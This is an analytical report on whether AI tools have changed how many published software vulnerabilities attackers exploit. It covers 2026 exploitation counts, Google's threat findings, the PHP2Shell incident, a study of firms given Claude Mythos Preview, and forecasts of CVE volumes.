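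These results also don't measure reliability. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 smaller challenges at least once, and FORGE records an agent's best result during a run. A model with a 30% chance of success on each attempt would succeed at least once in five independent attempts 83% of the time, because the chance of failing every time is 0.7⁵, or 17%. Failed attempts matter little if attackers have their own copy of the software and can practise in private. They matter more if attackers have to experiment on a victim's live system, where each failure could crash it or alert someone. An exploit that works on only some machines is also less useful in a mass attack.

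Lbath and colleagues point out that benchmark scores don't show how much work a human still had to do. Their framework gives its highest ratings only to systems that work on real software without human help, and the top rating only to those that also choose their own targets. By October 2025, agents could find, confirm and patch real flaws with no human intervention, and within months open-weight models matched them at finding and confirming. This is better evidence of practical ability than a benchmark score. But the framework doesn't cover what an attacker does after proving that a flaw is real, and that proof may be a working exploit.

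Anthropic's study of Firefox and Windows patches likewise distinguishes writing an exploit from carrying out an attack, which also requires finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection. Writing the exploit used to be the step that depended most on scarce experts, and Anthropic considers that obstacle largely gone. In public records up to 2026, Lbath and colleagues found no noticeable change in the delay between a vulnerability's disclosure and attacks on it. If the need for experts had been the only obstacle, that delay should be much shorter by now.

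## Have attackers exploited more vulnerabilities since AI tools improved?

Attackers exploited more vulnerabilities in 2026 than in 2025, according to every major count. But the number of published CVEs grew even faster, so the exploited share was flat or falling up to August 2026. However, attackers seem to have used a larger share of the most dangerous flaws, and they started to use more flaws in the first weeks after publication. These are possible exceptions to the overall trend, and AI-written exploits would probably show up there first.

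Most of this data predates the strongest AI tools. Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026 and GLM 5.3 in August, so figures for the first half of 2026 mostly reflect attacks made with weaker tools.

### More exploited flaws in a much longer list

VulnCheck found the first evidence of exploitation for 495 CVEs in the first half of 2026. Garrity reports that this was 10% more than in the previous six months. VulnCheck recorded 884 for all of 2025, which implies about 434 in the first half of that year and an increase of about 14% over twelve months. VulnCheck's annual count grew by 20% in 2024 and 15% in 2025, so growth did not speed up in the first half of 2026.

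VulnCheck's own CVE entries don't explain the increase. It published the entries for 34 of the 495 vulnerabilities, compared with 81 of the 884 in 2025. Excluding those entries from both periods, the count was still about 15% higher than in the average half-year of 2025.

The number of published CVEs grew by 45% in six months, so the period ratio fell to 1.4%, about half its peak of 2.7% in late 2023.

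Counting only CVEs exploited within a fixed time after publication gives a fairer comparison between years. Garrity counts about 200 CVEs from the first half of 2026 that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication, compared with 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. He doesn't say that the two older figures cover half-years, but they must, because his breakdown by age of the 884 flaws from 2025 includes 334 with evidence of exploitation within 31 days.

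The table combines his counts with the number of CVEs published in each half-year. The CVE numbers come from Zero Day Clock, a website that merges VulnCheck's and CISA's catalogues with two European ones.

| | Half of 2024 | Half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVEs published | About 20,000 | About 24,000 | About 36,000 |
| Exploited within 31 days | 196 | 194 | About 200 |
| Share | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.6% |

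For the share to stay at 0.8%, attackers would have had to exploit about 290 of the 2026 CVEs within 31 days. The count of 200 may still rise a little as late evidence comes in, but probably not by 90.

The share of published CVEs that attackers exploit can fall without attackers doing worse. Zero Day Clock shows the numbers of published and exploited CVEs side by side but doesn't calculate the share, because the CVE programme has allowed more organisations to issue CVE numbers. Many of the additional CVEs may be flaws that no attacker would want, even with a free exploit.

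The kinds of software under attack have also changed. Programs for managing website content, including WordPress and its add-ons, accounted for a third of VulnCheck's 495 exploited vulnerabilities, a larger share than in the past. Exploits that take little effort to write should matter most for this sort of software. But the trend started before AI could write good exploits. In Zero Day Clock's data, exploited flaws in website software rose from 6.1 a month in 2021 to 25.8 a month in 2026, while those in operating systems hardly changed.

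### Google's count grew faster

Google's count is much smaller than VulnCheck's but shows faster growth. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hacking groups, published *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* on 30 September 2026. The team counted 141 vulnerabilities that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, as Greig (2026) reports in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*.

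Over the same eight months, monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 to 10,740. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that attackers exploited 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, or one in 431. Its figures imply about 60,800 disclosures.

The next table uses monthly averages because the two periods have different lengths. The 2025 CVE count of 48,174 comes from VulnCheck's annual report. The n-day row is the total minus the zero-days, and is approximate because Google rounded its zero-day averages.

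| Monthly average | 2025 | January to August 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVEs disclosed | 4,000 | 7,600 | +89% |
| Exploited | 10.6 | 17.6 | +67% |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 | +38% |
| N-days | 2.6 | 6.6 | About 2.5 times |
| Exploited and rated high risk | 2.3 | 9.4 | 4 times |
| Exploited and rated lower | 8.3 | 8.3 | None |
| Exploited share | 0.26% | 0.23% | −12% |

In Google's data, the exploited share fell by 12%, but with only 127 and 141 cases, that could easily be chance. Attackers had also had less time to exploit the 2026 flaws when the count ended. The overall share probably didn't change.

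The subheading of Woollacott's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026), however, reports that exploitation grew by "almost 100%". The article doesn't explain the comparison, and its monthly averages of 10.5 and 18 give growth of about 71%. The higher figure would be right for January to August of each year if only about 70 of the 127 vulnerabilities from 2025 belonged to those months. Even if exploitation had doubled, that would not show that the share of vulnerabilities exploited had risen much, because disclosures nearly doubled too.

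All of the growth in Google's count came from flaws that its analysts rate as high risk. Kelli Vanderlee, one of those analysts, told Greig that a high-risk rating means attackers could exploit the flaw reliably, usually on a large scale, and with few obstacles. The number of other flaws exploited stayed at 8.3 a month, although there were far more of them.

Woollacott reports that disclosures of high-risk flaws rose from 131 in January to 350 in August, which gave attackers more to choose from. But this probably explains only part of the increase in exploited flaws. If 131 a month was typical of 2025, and the monthly average for 2026 was about halfway between 131 and 350, attackers exploited about 1.8% of high-risk flaws in 2025 and 3.9% in 2026. Both assumptions are guesses. The result would also be partly circular if Google's analysts raise a flaw's rating after they see attacks on it.

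If the estimate is roughly right, attackers are using more of the kinds of flaws that have always suited them rather than moving into obscure ones. This fits the economic argument that the lack of an exploit mainly keeps attackers from using flaws they would otherwise find attractive.

Google's team gave AI as a possible reason for the growth in n-days, since attackers may find it easier to have AI tools study patches, announcements and published exploit code than to look for new zero-days. The team didn't claim to have seen AI used in each case.

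Zero-days grew too. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a monthly average of 11, including 22 in August alone. The other seven months averaged about nine. August's 22 zero-days were 0.2% of 10,740 disclosures, the same proportion as in 2025, so even this one-month jump only brought the zero-day share back to its earlier level.

Zero Day Clock's wider list shows something similar for the summer. It had 485 newly listed vulnerabilities for the first half of 2026 and 674 by the end of August, so the monthly average rose from 81 in the first half to about 95 in July and August. Monthly disclosures rose from 6,000 to about 11,000, so the period ratio fell from about 1.3% to 0.9%.

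### Are attacks coming sooner?

Attackers can exploit vulnerabilities sooner after publication without exploiting more of them. Suppose attackers will eventually exploit 300 of 20,000 CVEs, and AI halves the time from publication to attack for each one. Defenders then have less time to patch, and attackers exploit more of the 300 within 90 days of publication, but the final share is still 1.5%.

Studies of how quickly attackers exploit flaws also measure different things. In VulnCheck's data, the median time from publication to first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. That data covers flaws of every age, including some that had been public for more than four years. The security company Rapid7 found that the median time from publication to a place in CISA's catalogue fell from 8.5 days to 5.0 days in 2025. That figure depends on how quickly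 both CISA and attackers act.

VulnCheck's median is easier to check because Garrity shows the age of the flaws it is based on. The table halves the 2025 figures to make them comparable with six months of 2026.

| Time from publication to first evidence | Average half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 128 | 116 |
| 1 to 31 days | 40 | 75 |
| 32 to 365 days | 114 | 156 |
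| 1 to 2 years | 46 | 56 |
| 2 to 4 years | 58 | 37 |
| More than 4 years | 56 | 55 |
| Total | 442 | 495 |

The median fell partly because VulnCheck added fewer flaws that were two to four years old and more that were a few months old. That can happen even if no attacker works faster. Suppose attackers start using 100 recent flaws and 100 old ones every half-year. If software makers publish 50% more flaws and attackers use the same fraction of them, the figures become 150 recent and 100 old. The typical exploited flaw is then younger only because more flaws were published.

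One row, exploitation that began between one and 31 days after publication, grew faster than the number of published CVEs, rising from 40 cases to 75. Its share of all CVEs published in the same period rose by about a quarter, from about 0.17% to 0.21%. Google's n-days, also as a share of published CVEs, rose by about a third. Attackers using AI to turn patches into exploits would cause this kind of increase.

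The evidence is still weak, because both results rest on fewer than 100 cases a year or half-year, and chance could explain either. They are also not independent, because VulnCheck collects public reports of attacks, including Google's. Some of the change in VulnCheck's table could also come from software makers publishing CVE entries a few days earlier than before, which would move attacks that used to fall on the day of publication into the next row. The total for the two rows rose from 168 to 191, much less than the number of CVEs did.

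Rapid7 counted 146 newly disclosed vulnerabilities with severity scores of 7 or more that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. Published CVEs grew by only about a fifth that year, so the share exploited would have risen substantially. But VulnCheck's longer list shows no such jump, with 196 CVEs exploited within 31 days in a half-year of 2024 and 194 in a half-year of 2025. The doubling may reflect changes in what Rapid7 can confirm.

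In one case in September 2026, attackers began using a flaw in GitLab, which companies use to store and manage their code, one day after the flaw was disclosed (Arghire, 2026, *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure*). The flaw let anyone read files on the server without logging in.

Google's main example is CVE-2026-1731, a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. An AI agent made by Hacktron AI found it without human direction, and BeyondTrust's customers learned of it in February 2026. Google saw one group of attackers use it within four days, and five more groups followed within a week of disclosure. The groups stole data and installed malware, including programs that mine cryptocurrency.

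This is good evidence that attackers move quickly, but it says little about the exploited share. Six groups using one flaw add one CVE to the count, just as a single group would. Software that gives access to a company's computers from outside was an obvious target long before AI. Nor does the case show that the attackers used AI, since the agent that found the flaw was working for defenders. Mascellino reports that Google regards confirmed attacks on AI-found flaws as an early indicator and not yet a trend. (By VulnCheck's count, attackers had exploited 1.3% of such flaws by mid-2026.)

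### What attackers have done with AI

The first documented case of a criminal having a zero-day exploit that AI is believed to have helped develop dates from May 2026. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the attacker's plan to use the exploit widely. Google, which believes AI helped to develop it, discovered the plan and may have prevented the attack.

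The case matters because it involves a real criminal, whereas most evidence that AI can write exploits comes from laboratories. But it adds at most one vulnerability to the count, and perhaps none if the attack never took place. It also depends on Google's judgement about how the code was written. Google Threat Intelligence Group's full report (2026) describes a broader move from early experiments to "industrial-scale application of generative models" in attackers' work.

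By November, Google had found attacks closer to the automated ones that Anthropic and Epoch AI had warned about. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, argues that attackers' use of AI agents has crossed "a significant threshold". Riley's *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (2026) reports that one framework turned patches into exploits with no human involvement. Markovic's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that the system also launched them.

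A system that does both jobs could work through newly patched flaws much faster than a human team. If many attackers had one, the effect should appear in the row for flaws exploited within 31 days. One framework shows that this is possible, but it does not show how many vulnerabilities attackers have exploited this way.

Other observers described a more modest change in the first half of the year. Recorded Future (2026), a threat intelligence company, found that most AI-enabled attacks it saw added to existing methods rather than replacing them with fully autonomous operations. In July, a VulnCheck researcher judged that AI was helping people who look for vulnerabilities more than people who exploit them (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). Both assessments predate Google's November findings and describe the months before GLM 5.3 came out.

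Documented cases probably understate how much attackers use AI. Victims can sometimes recover an exploit, but they can rarely tell from the code who or what wrote it. AI companies can see misuse of the models they run themselves, as Anthropic did with the 832 accounts it banned. They can't see misuse of open-weight models, which careful attackers can run on private machines to avoid detection.

AI can also raise the number of exploited vulnerabilities by giving attackers new software to attack. VulnCheck found 28 newly exploited flaws in AI products in the first half of 2026, about 6% of its total, and its canaries detected attacks on ten of them. In Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, intruders stole login details, installed cryptocurrency miners and tried to move to other machines. Such attacks would add to the count even if no attacker used AI. Mascellino reports that Google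 tracked more than 1,500 disclosed flaws in AI-related software in 2026 and confirmed attacks on only a handful.

### October 2026

In October 2026 a run of severe flaws in widely used software, which some called "Black October", forced companies and governments to take websites offline. The most serious were two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind much of the web. Under the right conditions the pair, known as PHP2Shell, let someone run code on a server without logging in, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

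PHP's developers had known about one of the flaws since a security audit in 2024. Work on it stalled because they disagreed about how to fix it and nobody knew how to turn it into a working attack, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). That changed in August 2026, after a review by AI companies. Two security teams, Calif and Wiz, had used AI models from OpenAI and Google to find the flaws and build exploits for them, according to *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026), a software developer's account of that week.

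PHP2Shell is the clearest example so far of AI supplying the reliable exploit that a flaw needed to be dangerous. The software was widely used, and the flaw was in a place attractive to attackers. The laboratory tests suggest that other flaws also lack only a reliable exploit. However, the people who built the PHP2Shell exploits were working for the defenders.

The coordinated release of the fix then went wrong. On 20 October, someone revealed the flaws' existence and CVE numbers on the discussion site Hacker News, without explaining how the flaws worked. PHP brought its release forward a day, to 21 October, according to *PHP2Shell* (2026) by The Hacker News, a news outlet unrelated to the discussion site. The PHP Foundation also blamed Calif for a leaked video of an exploit, and blamed another company, Chainguard, for publishing fixes too early, according to Silcock.

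Attackers may not have needed the leak. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit PHP2Shell four days before the patches came out, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). That makes PHP2Shell a zero-day. The attacker could have learned of the flaws during the private repair work or found them independently. They may have used AI, but nobody has documented that they did.

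The danger will last for years. The security company Mallory counted about 884,000 servers on the internet that reported a version of PHP too old to receive a fix, or 59% of those that reported a version at all. Not all of them are necessarily vulnerable, but if many are, attackers have a reliable exploit for a very large number of targets, and the work-averse attacker model predicts that they will keep using it before they put work into another. A flaw like this can cause many more break-ins while adding only two CVEs to the exploited count, and may draw attackers away from other flaws.

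GitLab had two flaws with the maximum severity score of 10 in the same month. Attackers used one of them, CVE-2026-97229, against the developers of Alpine Linux, a version of the Linux operating system, according to Arghire (2026), in *Max-Severity GitLab Vulnerability Exploited Against Alpine Linux*. The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026) calls it an attempt, which is enough for a flaw to count as exploited under CISA's definition. It is therefore unclear whether the attack succeeded, but Alpine rebuilt the server and found that updating GitLab had not been enough, because the flaw was also in its copy of Ruby, the programming language GitLab uses.

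The second GitLab flaw, CVE-2026-110264, needed another update because the 12 October fixes did not cover it, according to eSecurity Planet's *GitLab Patches Second 10.0 RCE Flaw in October, Forcing Another Security Update* (2026). Another PHP flaw that could let attackers run code became public two days after the PHP2Shell patches, and PHP was still preparing the fix on 19 November, Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*. Severity alone is not enough reason to count either flaw as exploited.

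At least three CVEs in the October wave have reports of attacks or attempted attacks. AI's role is well documented in the discovery of the PHP flaws and in the first exploits for them, but not in the attacks.

Three CVEs make almost no difference to the exploited share. If disclosures in October stayed near August's level of about 10,700, attackers would have to exploit about 107 of them within 90 days to match the old rate of 1%. Before AI tools improved, they usually exploited about 40 a month. Even twice that number would be a lower share than in 2024.

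CISA's is the only broad count that covers October and November. By 27 November, the agency had added 324 entries to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, 45% more than in the same period of 2025. If disclosures stayed near their August level through the autumn, about twice as many CVEs were published in those eleven months as a year earlier. The ratio of CISA's additions to published CVEs would then have fallen from about 0.5% to under 0.4%. CISA's new web form for nominations may have added entries, so the true fall could be larger.

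CISA's total doesn't show whether attacks on newly published flaws increased in October. The 90-day window for a CVE published on 31 October closes on 29 January 2027, and some evidence will arrive after that.

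## Do vulnerabilities found by AI get attacked more often?

Based on evidence up to autumn 2026, attackers probably don't use vulnerabilities found by AI much more often than others. They had used 1.3% of the vulnerabilities in the largest count of those found by AI, close to the rate for recent vulnerabilities in general. When Anthropic gave some of the largest US firms a model that is very good at finding vulnerabilities, the firms disclosed far more of them, but the number that attackers used barely changed.

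Whether attackers use AI-found flaws as often as others affects the forecast because AI that finds flaws increases the number published. Suppose attackers use 10 of 1,000 new CVEs, or 1%, and AI then finds another 1,000 flaws. If attackers ignore all the extra flaws, the share halves to 0.5%, an effect called dilution, but defenders still face 10 exploited flaws. If attackers use the extra flaws at the same rate as the others, the share stays at 1% and the number of exploited flaws doubles to 20. A forecaster therefore has to judge how attractive the added flaws are to attackers, as well as how much better attackers get at writing exploits.

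### Fourteen of 1,061

Garrity combined the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative's list of CVEs credited to AI with his own list of flaws credited to Anthropic. By mid-2026, attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 CVEs on the combined list. VulnCheck's canaries recorded attacks on four of the 14. The affected products range from Windows and the Linux kernel to the blogging software Ghost.

The 1.3% rate is quite uncertain because it is based on only 14 cases. Treating the 1,061 as a random sample of AI-found flaws gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8% to 2.2%. Garrity compares the 1.3% with the 1.4% for all vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 and concludes that AI-found flaws are not inherently more likely to attract attackers. But the interval means they could be attacked anywhere from a little over half to about one and a half times as often as vulnerabilities overall.

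The two figures are also not directly comparable, because the 1.4% is a period ratio, which counts attacks on old flaws, while the 1.3% follows one group of CVEs. A better baseline is the share of CVEs with evidence of exploitation within 90 days, which is just over 1%. Garrity doesn't give the ages of the AI-found flaws, but most are probably recent, so attackers may have used slightly more of them than of other flaws of the same age. With 14 cases, the difference is too small to be sure of.

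It is also hard to know which flaws AI found. CVE records have no standard tag for AI finds, and Markovic reports that Google's analysts think public data undercount them. One reason is that cloud companies often fix flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE number. Lbath and colleagues count a record as an AI find only if its credit, or a list from an AI lab or vendor, names the AI system or its operator. A flaw that someone found with a chatbot but reported under their own name would count as a human find. The known AI finds probably over-represent those that companies wanted to publicise.

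Garrity also looked at Anthropic's findings separately. Anthropic reported 23,019 findings by Claude, of which 126 had become published CVEs, and attackers had exploited one of those, the Ghost flaw. That is 0.8%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.1% to more than 4%, so the figure is not very informative by itself. The Ghost case shows that a flaw found by AI can add to the number of exploited vulnerabilities, though nobody knows whether attackers would have found it without the disclosure.

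The findings without a CVE may affect the share more. If all 23,019 became CVEs, they would equal almost half the number published worldwide in 2025. Many may be duplicates or too minor to list, but even a fraction would noticeably increase the share's denominator.

### More serious, but rarely high-risk

Attackers prize flaws that allow remote code execution, which means running their own programs on somebody else's computer over a network. According to Markovic, half of the flaws that Google Threat Intelligence Group identified as likely AI finds allow this, compared with 26% of the others. Google's own risk ratings, which differ from the standard severity scores, point the same way:

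| Google's risk rating | Likely found by AI | Found by other means |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 39% | 69% |
| Medium | 58% | 28% |
| Remainder, presumably high or critical | 3% | 3% |

The last row suggests that AI-found vulnerabilities are not the ones attackers want, contrary to the headline on Markovic's article. AI-found flaws are much more often rated medium-risk than other flaws are, but the share rated higher is about the same. All of the growth in exploited flaws that Google saw in 2026 came from those it rates high-risk. If AI-found flaws are no more likely to be high-risk than others, we would expect attackers to exploit them at a similar rate.

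Google's analysts think the difference in severity arises largely because researchers ask their AI agents to examine important infrastructure and the boundaries that separate ordinary users from administrators. An AI that searched every small program on the internet might find flaws that are less severe on average.

Lbath and colleagues looked only at organisations that were already issuing CVE numbers in 2025, so that newcomers could not affect the result. Among them, the proportion of CVEs with a severity score of 7 or more rose from 46% in 2025 to 57% between July and October 2026. That makes it harder to explain the falling exploited share by saying that the new flaws are all minor.

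### Thirteen firms with a stronger model

Comparing AI-found flaws with other flaws can't show what would have happened without AI. The best attempt to find out is a study of Project Glasswing by Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London. Through the project, on 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave 12 organisations, including itself, Microsoft, Google, Apple and Cisco, access to Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own and open-source software. Some had already used the model for several weeks. IBM joined in May, and on 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations, which it didn't name.

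Mosk uses a method called difference-in-differences. If disclosures triple at firms with the model and grow by half at similar firms without it, the estimated effect of the model is a doubling, because 3 divided by 1.5 is 2. The estimate is valid only if disclosures would otherwise have grown at the same rate in both groups.

He compares the 13 Glasswing firms with 267 Chinese firms, which could not use any of Anthropic's models during the period, and with 26 large non-Chinese firms, such as Oracle, Intel and Fortinet. Some of the non-Chinese firms may have got the model in the June expansion, so comparisons with them stop at the end of May.

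The number of flaws that the Glasswing firms disclosed more than doubled relative to the Chinese firms, an increase of about 36 a month per firm. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose about two and a half times, and those of flaws that an attacker can use remotely without an account roughly doubled. As a check, Mosk tested for an effect as if the launch had happened a year earlier and found none.

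Not all of the extra flaws were found by AI. Flaws credited to the firms' own security teams rose from about 4 to 32 a month per firm, but this was only about a third of the total increase. Outside researchers, who did not have Mythos Preview, also reported about three times as many flaws in these firms' products. Some of the growth may be due to weaker AI tools that anyone could buy. When Mosk allowed for an earlier public model, Claude Opus 4.6, the estimated increase due to Mythos Preview fell from about 120% to about 60%.

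### What happened to attacks

The table shows how the Glasswing firms changed relative to each comparison group after the launch. The starting figures are the Glasswing firms' own rates before the launch, which differ between columns because the columns cover different periods.

| Outcome | Relative to Chinese firms | Relative to 26 large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited within one month | Down 0.9 points from 1.4% | Down 0.6 points from 1.6%, could be chance |
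| Exploited within three months | Down 0.8 points from 1.7%, could be chance | Down 1.2 points from 1.9% |
| Already exploited when published | Down 0.8 points from 1.2% | Down 0.9 points from 1.4% |
| Public exploit code within three months | Down 0.7 points from 3.6%, could be chance | Up 0.9 points from 3.1%, could be chance |

The main result, in the top left, is that the share of the firms' vulnerabilities that attackers used within a month of publication fell by about two thirds. Each comparison shows a clear fall in one of the two time windows and an uncertain fall in the other. The most consistent result is a fall in the share of vulnerabilities that were already under attack when the firms published them.

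A lower share could mean fewer attacks or just more published flaws, so Mosk also counted the exploited vulnerabilities. After the launch, the Glasswing firms' total disclosures rose by at least two thirds, but they still disclosed about 6.5 vulnerabilities a month that attackers used within three months. He concludes that the share fell because the model helped the firms find flaws that attackers were not using. He found no evidence that attackers started using them after disclosure.

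One and three months after publication, the added flaws had about the same average EPSS scores as earlier flaws, so EPSS would have predicted more attacks as the number of disclosures grew. But early scores depend a lot on a flaw's published details, so they are a weak guide to the added flaws' actual risk.

Public exploit code also kept pace with disclosures in the comparison with the large non-Chinese firms. By that comparison, the number of Glasswing flaws with public code rose by about two thirds, while the number under attack did not rise. In the comparison with the Chinese firms, exploit code grew more slowly than disclosures. Mosk thinks that attackers have limited capacity and pick the flaws that promise the best return. That agrees with the economic argument that attackers need several things besides exploit code, and with the view of Pesoli and colleagues that cheaper discovery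 does not directly make attackers more capable.

### How firm is the result?

The count of exploited flaws after the launch covers only those published in April and May, and comes to about 13. If attackers had exploited the added flaws at the same rate as the old ones, we would expect about 22, and a count of 13 or fewer would occur by chance about 3% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that attackers used the added flaws less often, but a few late reports of exploitation would weaken it.

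Mosk says his counts rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change. For flaws exploited within three months, his estimate and its margin of error are consistent with anything from a fall of about two thirds to a rise of about 40%, relative to the other large firms. For flaws exploited within one month, the margin is wider, and a doubling remains possible.

Dilution also may not explain the full size of the fall. If the number of exploited flaws stays the same and disclosures rise by two thirds, the share should fall by 40%. Mosk estimates that it fell by two thirds in the three-month window, relative to the same large firms. His margin of error includes 40%, so there may be no discrepancy, but the true fall in those months was probably smaller than his estimate.

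The counts stop in May, before the biggest growth in disclosures. The Glasswing firms each published about 29 flaws a month in the six months before the launch and 116 a month in the six months after it. If the share exploited within a month fell from 1.4% to 0.5%, as the comparison with Chinese firms suggests, the number exploited would have risen from about five a month to seven or eight across all 13 firms. This assumes that the Chinese firms' rate stayed the same, and the margin of error is too wide to tell a rise from a fall. But the number of exploited flaws can rise somewhat even when the share exploited falls a lot.

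With only 13 firms, the usual formulas may overstate the precision of the results, and Mosk calls the fall in the share suggestive rather than established. The comparison with Chinese firms is also weakened because evidence of attacks on Chinese products usually takes months to appear. During the main study period, attackers exploited 59 of the Glasswing firms' flaws within three months of publication but only eight of the Chinese firms' flaws, so a change of two or three Chinese cases would shift the comparison.

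After the launch, outside researchers who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code than researchers with no such history, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. Some of these extra flaws may have been in the code of the 26 other large firms used for comparison, which would have increased those firms' disclosures and made the Glasswing effect look smaller than it was.

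Finally, the windows end after 90 days. Before the launch, the first evidence of attack came later than that for about a quarter of the Glasswing firms' exploited flaws. If attackers work slowly through a long list of new flaws, the extra attacks would fall outside the windows. Only five of the firms' vulnerabilities published after the launch were first attacked after disclosure but within 90 days, too few for Mosk to judge whether attackers had become faster.

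### Finding flaws before attackers do

The most hopeful reading of Project Glasswing is that defenders found some flaws that attackers would otherwise have found and used as zero-days, which Mosk calls pre-emption. Either pre-emption or dilution could explain the 60% to 70% fall in the share of flaws already under attack at publication. Firms often discover zero-days because someone caught an attacker using them, but when they find a flaw by searching their code, they usually haven't learned of it from an attack. So adding thousands of flaws from code searches dilutes the zero-day share even if attackers use as many zero-days as before.

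Pre-emption should reduce the number of zero-days, but that number did not change. It may be too early to see a reduction, because attackers had probably developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September before the launch. The Glasswing firms also have only about four zero-days a month, so a reduction could be hard to detect. If the model had prevented a quarter of them, there would have been 18 in six months instead of 24, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

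Defenders must also fix the flaws they find. Mosk checked how quickly the Glasswing firms fixed flaws reported to them by the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys vulnerabilities from researchers and passes them to the makers. The firms did not take longer to fix them, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributors also shipped most of their fixes as quickly as before. These figures leave out undisclosed flaws. Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month, most of them still undisclosed, while the extra disclosures in Mosk's data come to about 470 a month.

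### When attackers have the same tools

Mosk's results describe a period when defenders had a better model than attackers, who did not have Mythos Preview. It scored 57.2 on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits, compared with 40.7 for GPT-5.5, one of the best models then open to the public, and 21.4 for the open-weight GLM-5.2. Z.ai released the stronger GLM 5.3 in August 2026, and the last 90-day windows in Mosk's counts closed at the end of that month. Once attackers catch up, he expects the outcome to depend on the relative abilities of the two sides.

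The undisclosed flaws are the most obvious danger. An attacker with an equally good model could search the same code and find some of the same flaws before the developers fix them. Such attacks would add zero-days to the count, whereas pre-emption would prevent them. Models that work in similar ways may be especially likely to find the same flaws, though this can't be tested with Mosk's data.

Attackers could also make more use of flaws that are already public. During the study, they had only exploit code that others had published or that they could write with weaker tools. A model as good as Mythos Preview could turn more published fixes into reliable exploits.

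That would matter less if attackers' limited capacity is the main obstacle, unless AI also takes over the rest of the attack. There are signs that this has begun. Arghire (2026) reports in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* that attackers are using systems of several AI agents to speed up multi-step intrusions.

Defenders' better tools would keep increasing the number of published flaws. Oracle was not among the 13 Glasswing firms, but its disclosures rose from about 28 a month before the launch to about 719 a month between June and September. If other software makers follow, the exploited share could keep falling even while attackers use more flaws than before, because the total would grow faster. Users would have far more updates to install, and attackers with good models could exploit the flaws left open by any they missed.

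## How far could the exploited share rise or fall?

The exploited share probably halved in 2026. The period ratio was 1.8% in 2025 and is heading for about 0.9%, because the number of published CVEs grew about two and a half times while the number that attackers used grew by only about a fifth. For the ratio to return to its 2025 level, attackers would have to use many flaws that they now ignore, or the number of new CVEs would have to drop sharply.

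### Two numbers that grow separately

In 2025, VulnCheck recorded 884 newly exploited CVEs, and organisations published 48,174. The share in any later year depends on how much each number has grown since then:

share = 1.8% × (growth in exploited CVEs ÷ growth in published CVEs)

If both double, the share stays at 1.8%. If only publications double, it halves.

In September 2026, experts projected about 96,000 CVEs for the year, according to a CISA paper that Greig cites. That is about twice the 2025 total, so attackers would have had to exploit about 1,760 CVEs to keep the exploited share at 1.8%. Reaching 5% would have taken 4,800 exploited CVEs, 5.4 times as many as in 2025. If the number of exploited CVEs grew by 20% a year, as it did in 2024, and the number published stayed at 96,000 a year, reaching 5% would take more than nine years.

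The real total is already higher than 96,000. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that it had passed 100,000 by mid-November, and the Norwegian news article *Antallet sårbarheter har eksplodert* (Jørgenrud, 2026) gives the same figure a week later. Mosk's data imply that organisations published about 15,000 CVEs a month in September and October, compared with 10,740 in August. At that pace the year will end with roughly 120,000.

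With 120,000 CVEs, attackers would have to exploit about 2,200 to keep the share at 1.8% and 6,000 to raise it to 5%. Zero Day Clock had listed 674 newly exploited vulnerabilities by the end of August, and four more months at the summer rate of about 95 a month would bring the total to only about 1,050, or 0.9% of 120,000.

### How forecasts of CVE numbers went wrong

Forecasting the exploited share requires forecasting the number of published CVEs, which even specialists got badly wrong in 2026. On 11 February, FIRST (2026), the association that publishes EPSS scores, forecast a median of 59,427 CVEs for the year, with a 90% interval of 30,012 to 117,673.

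FIRST's earlier forecasts were good. It reports an average error of 7.48% for the 2025 total, though the final count of 49,972 was at the very top of its predicted range, according to Computer Weekly. For 2026, FIRST changed its method so that the interval could extend further above the median than below it.

In June FIRST raised its 2026 forecast to about 66,000 CVEs. Salivio (2026), in *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*, reports that disclosures were running 46.3% above the earlier projection. Gamblin (2026), one of FIRST's forecasters, got that figure in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* by comparing the first four months with a projection of 43,757 CVEs for the year, not with the median FIRST published in February. At the same rate, the 20,293 CVEs published by the end of April would amount to about 61,700 over twelve months, only 4% above that median.

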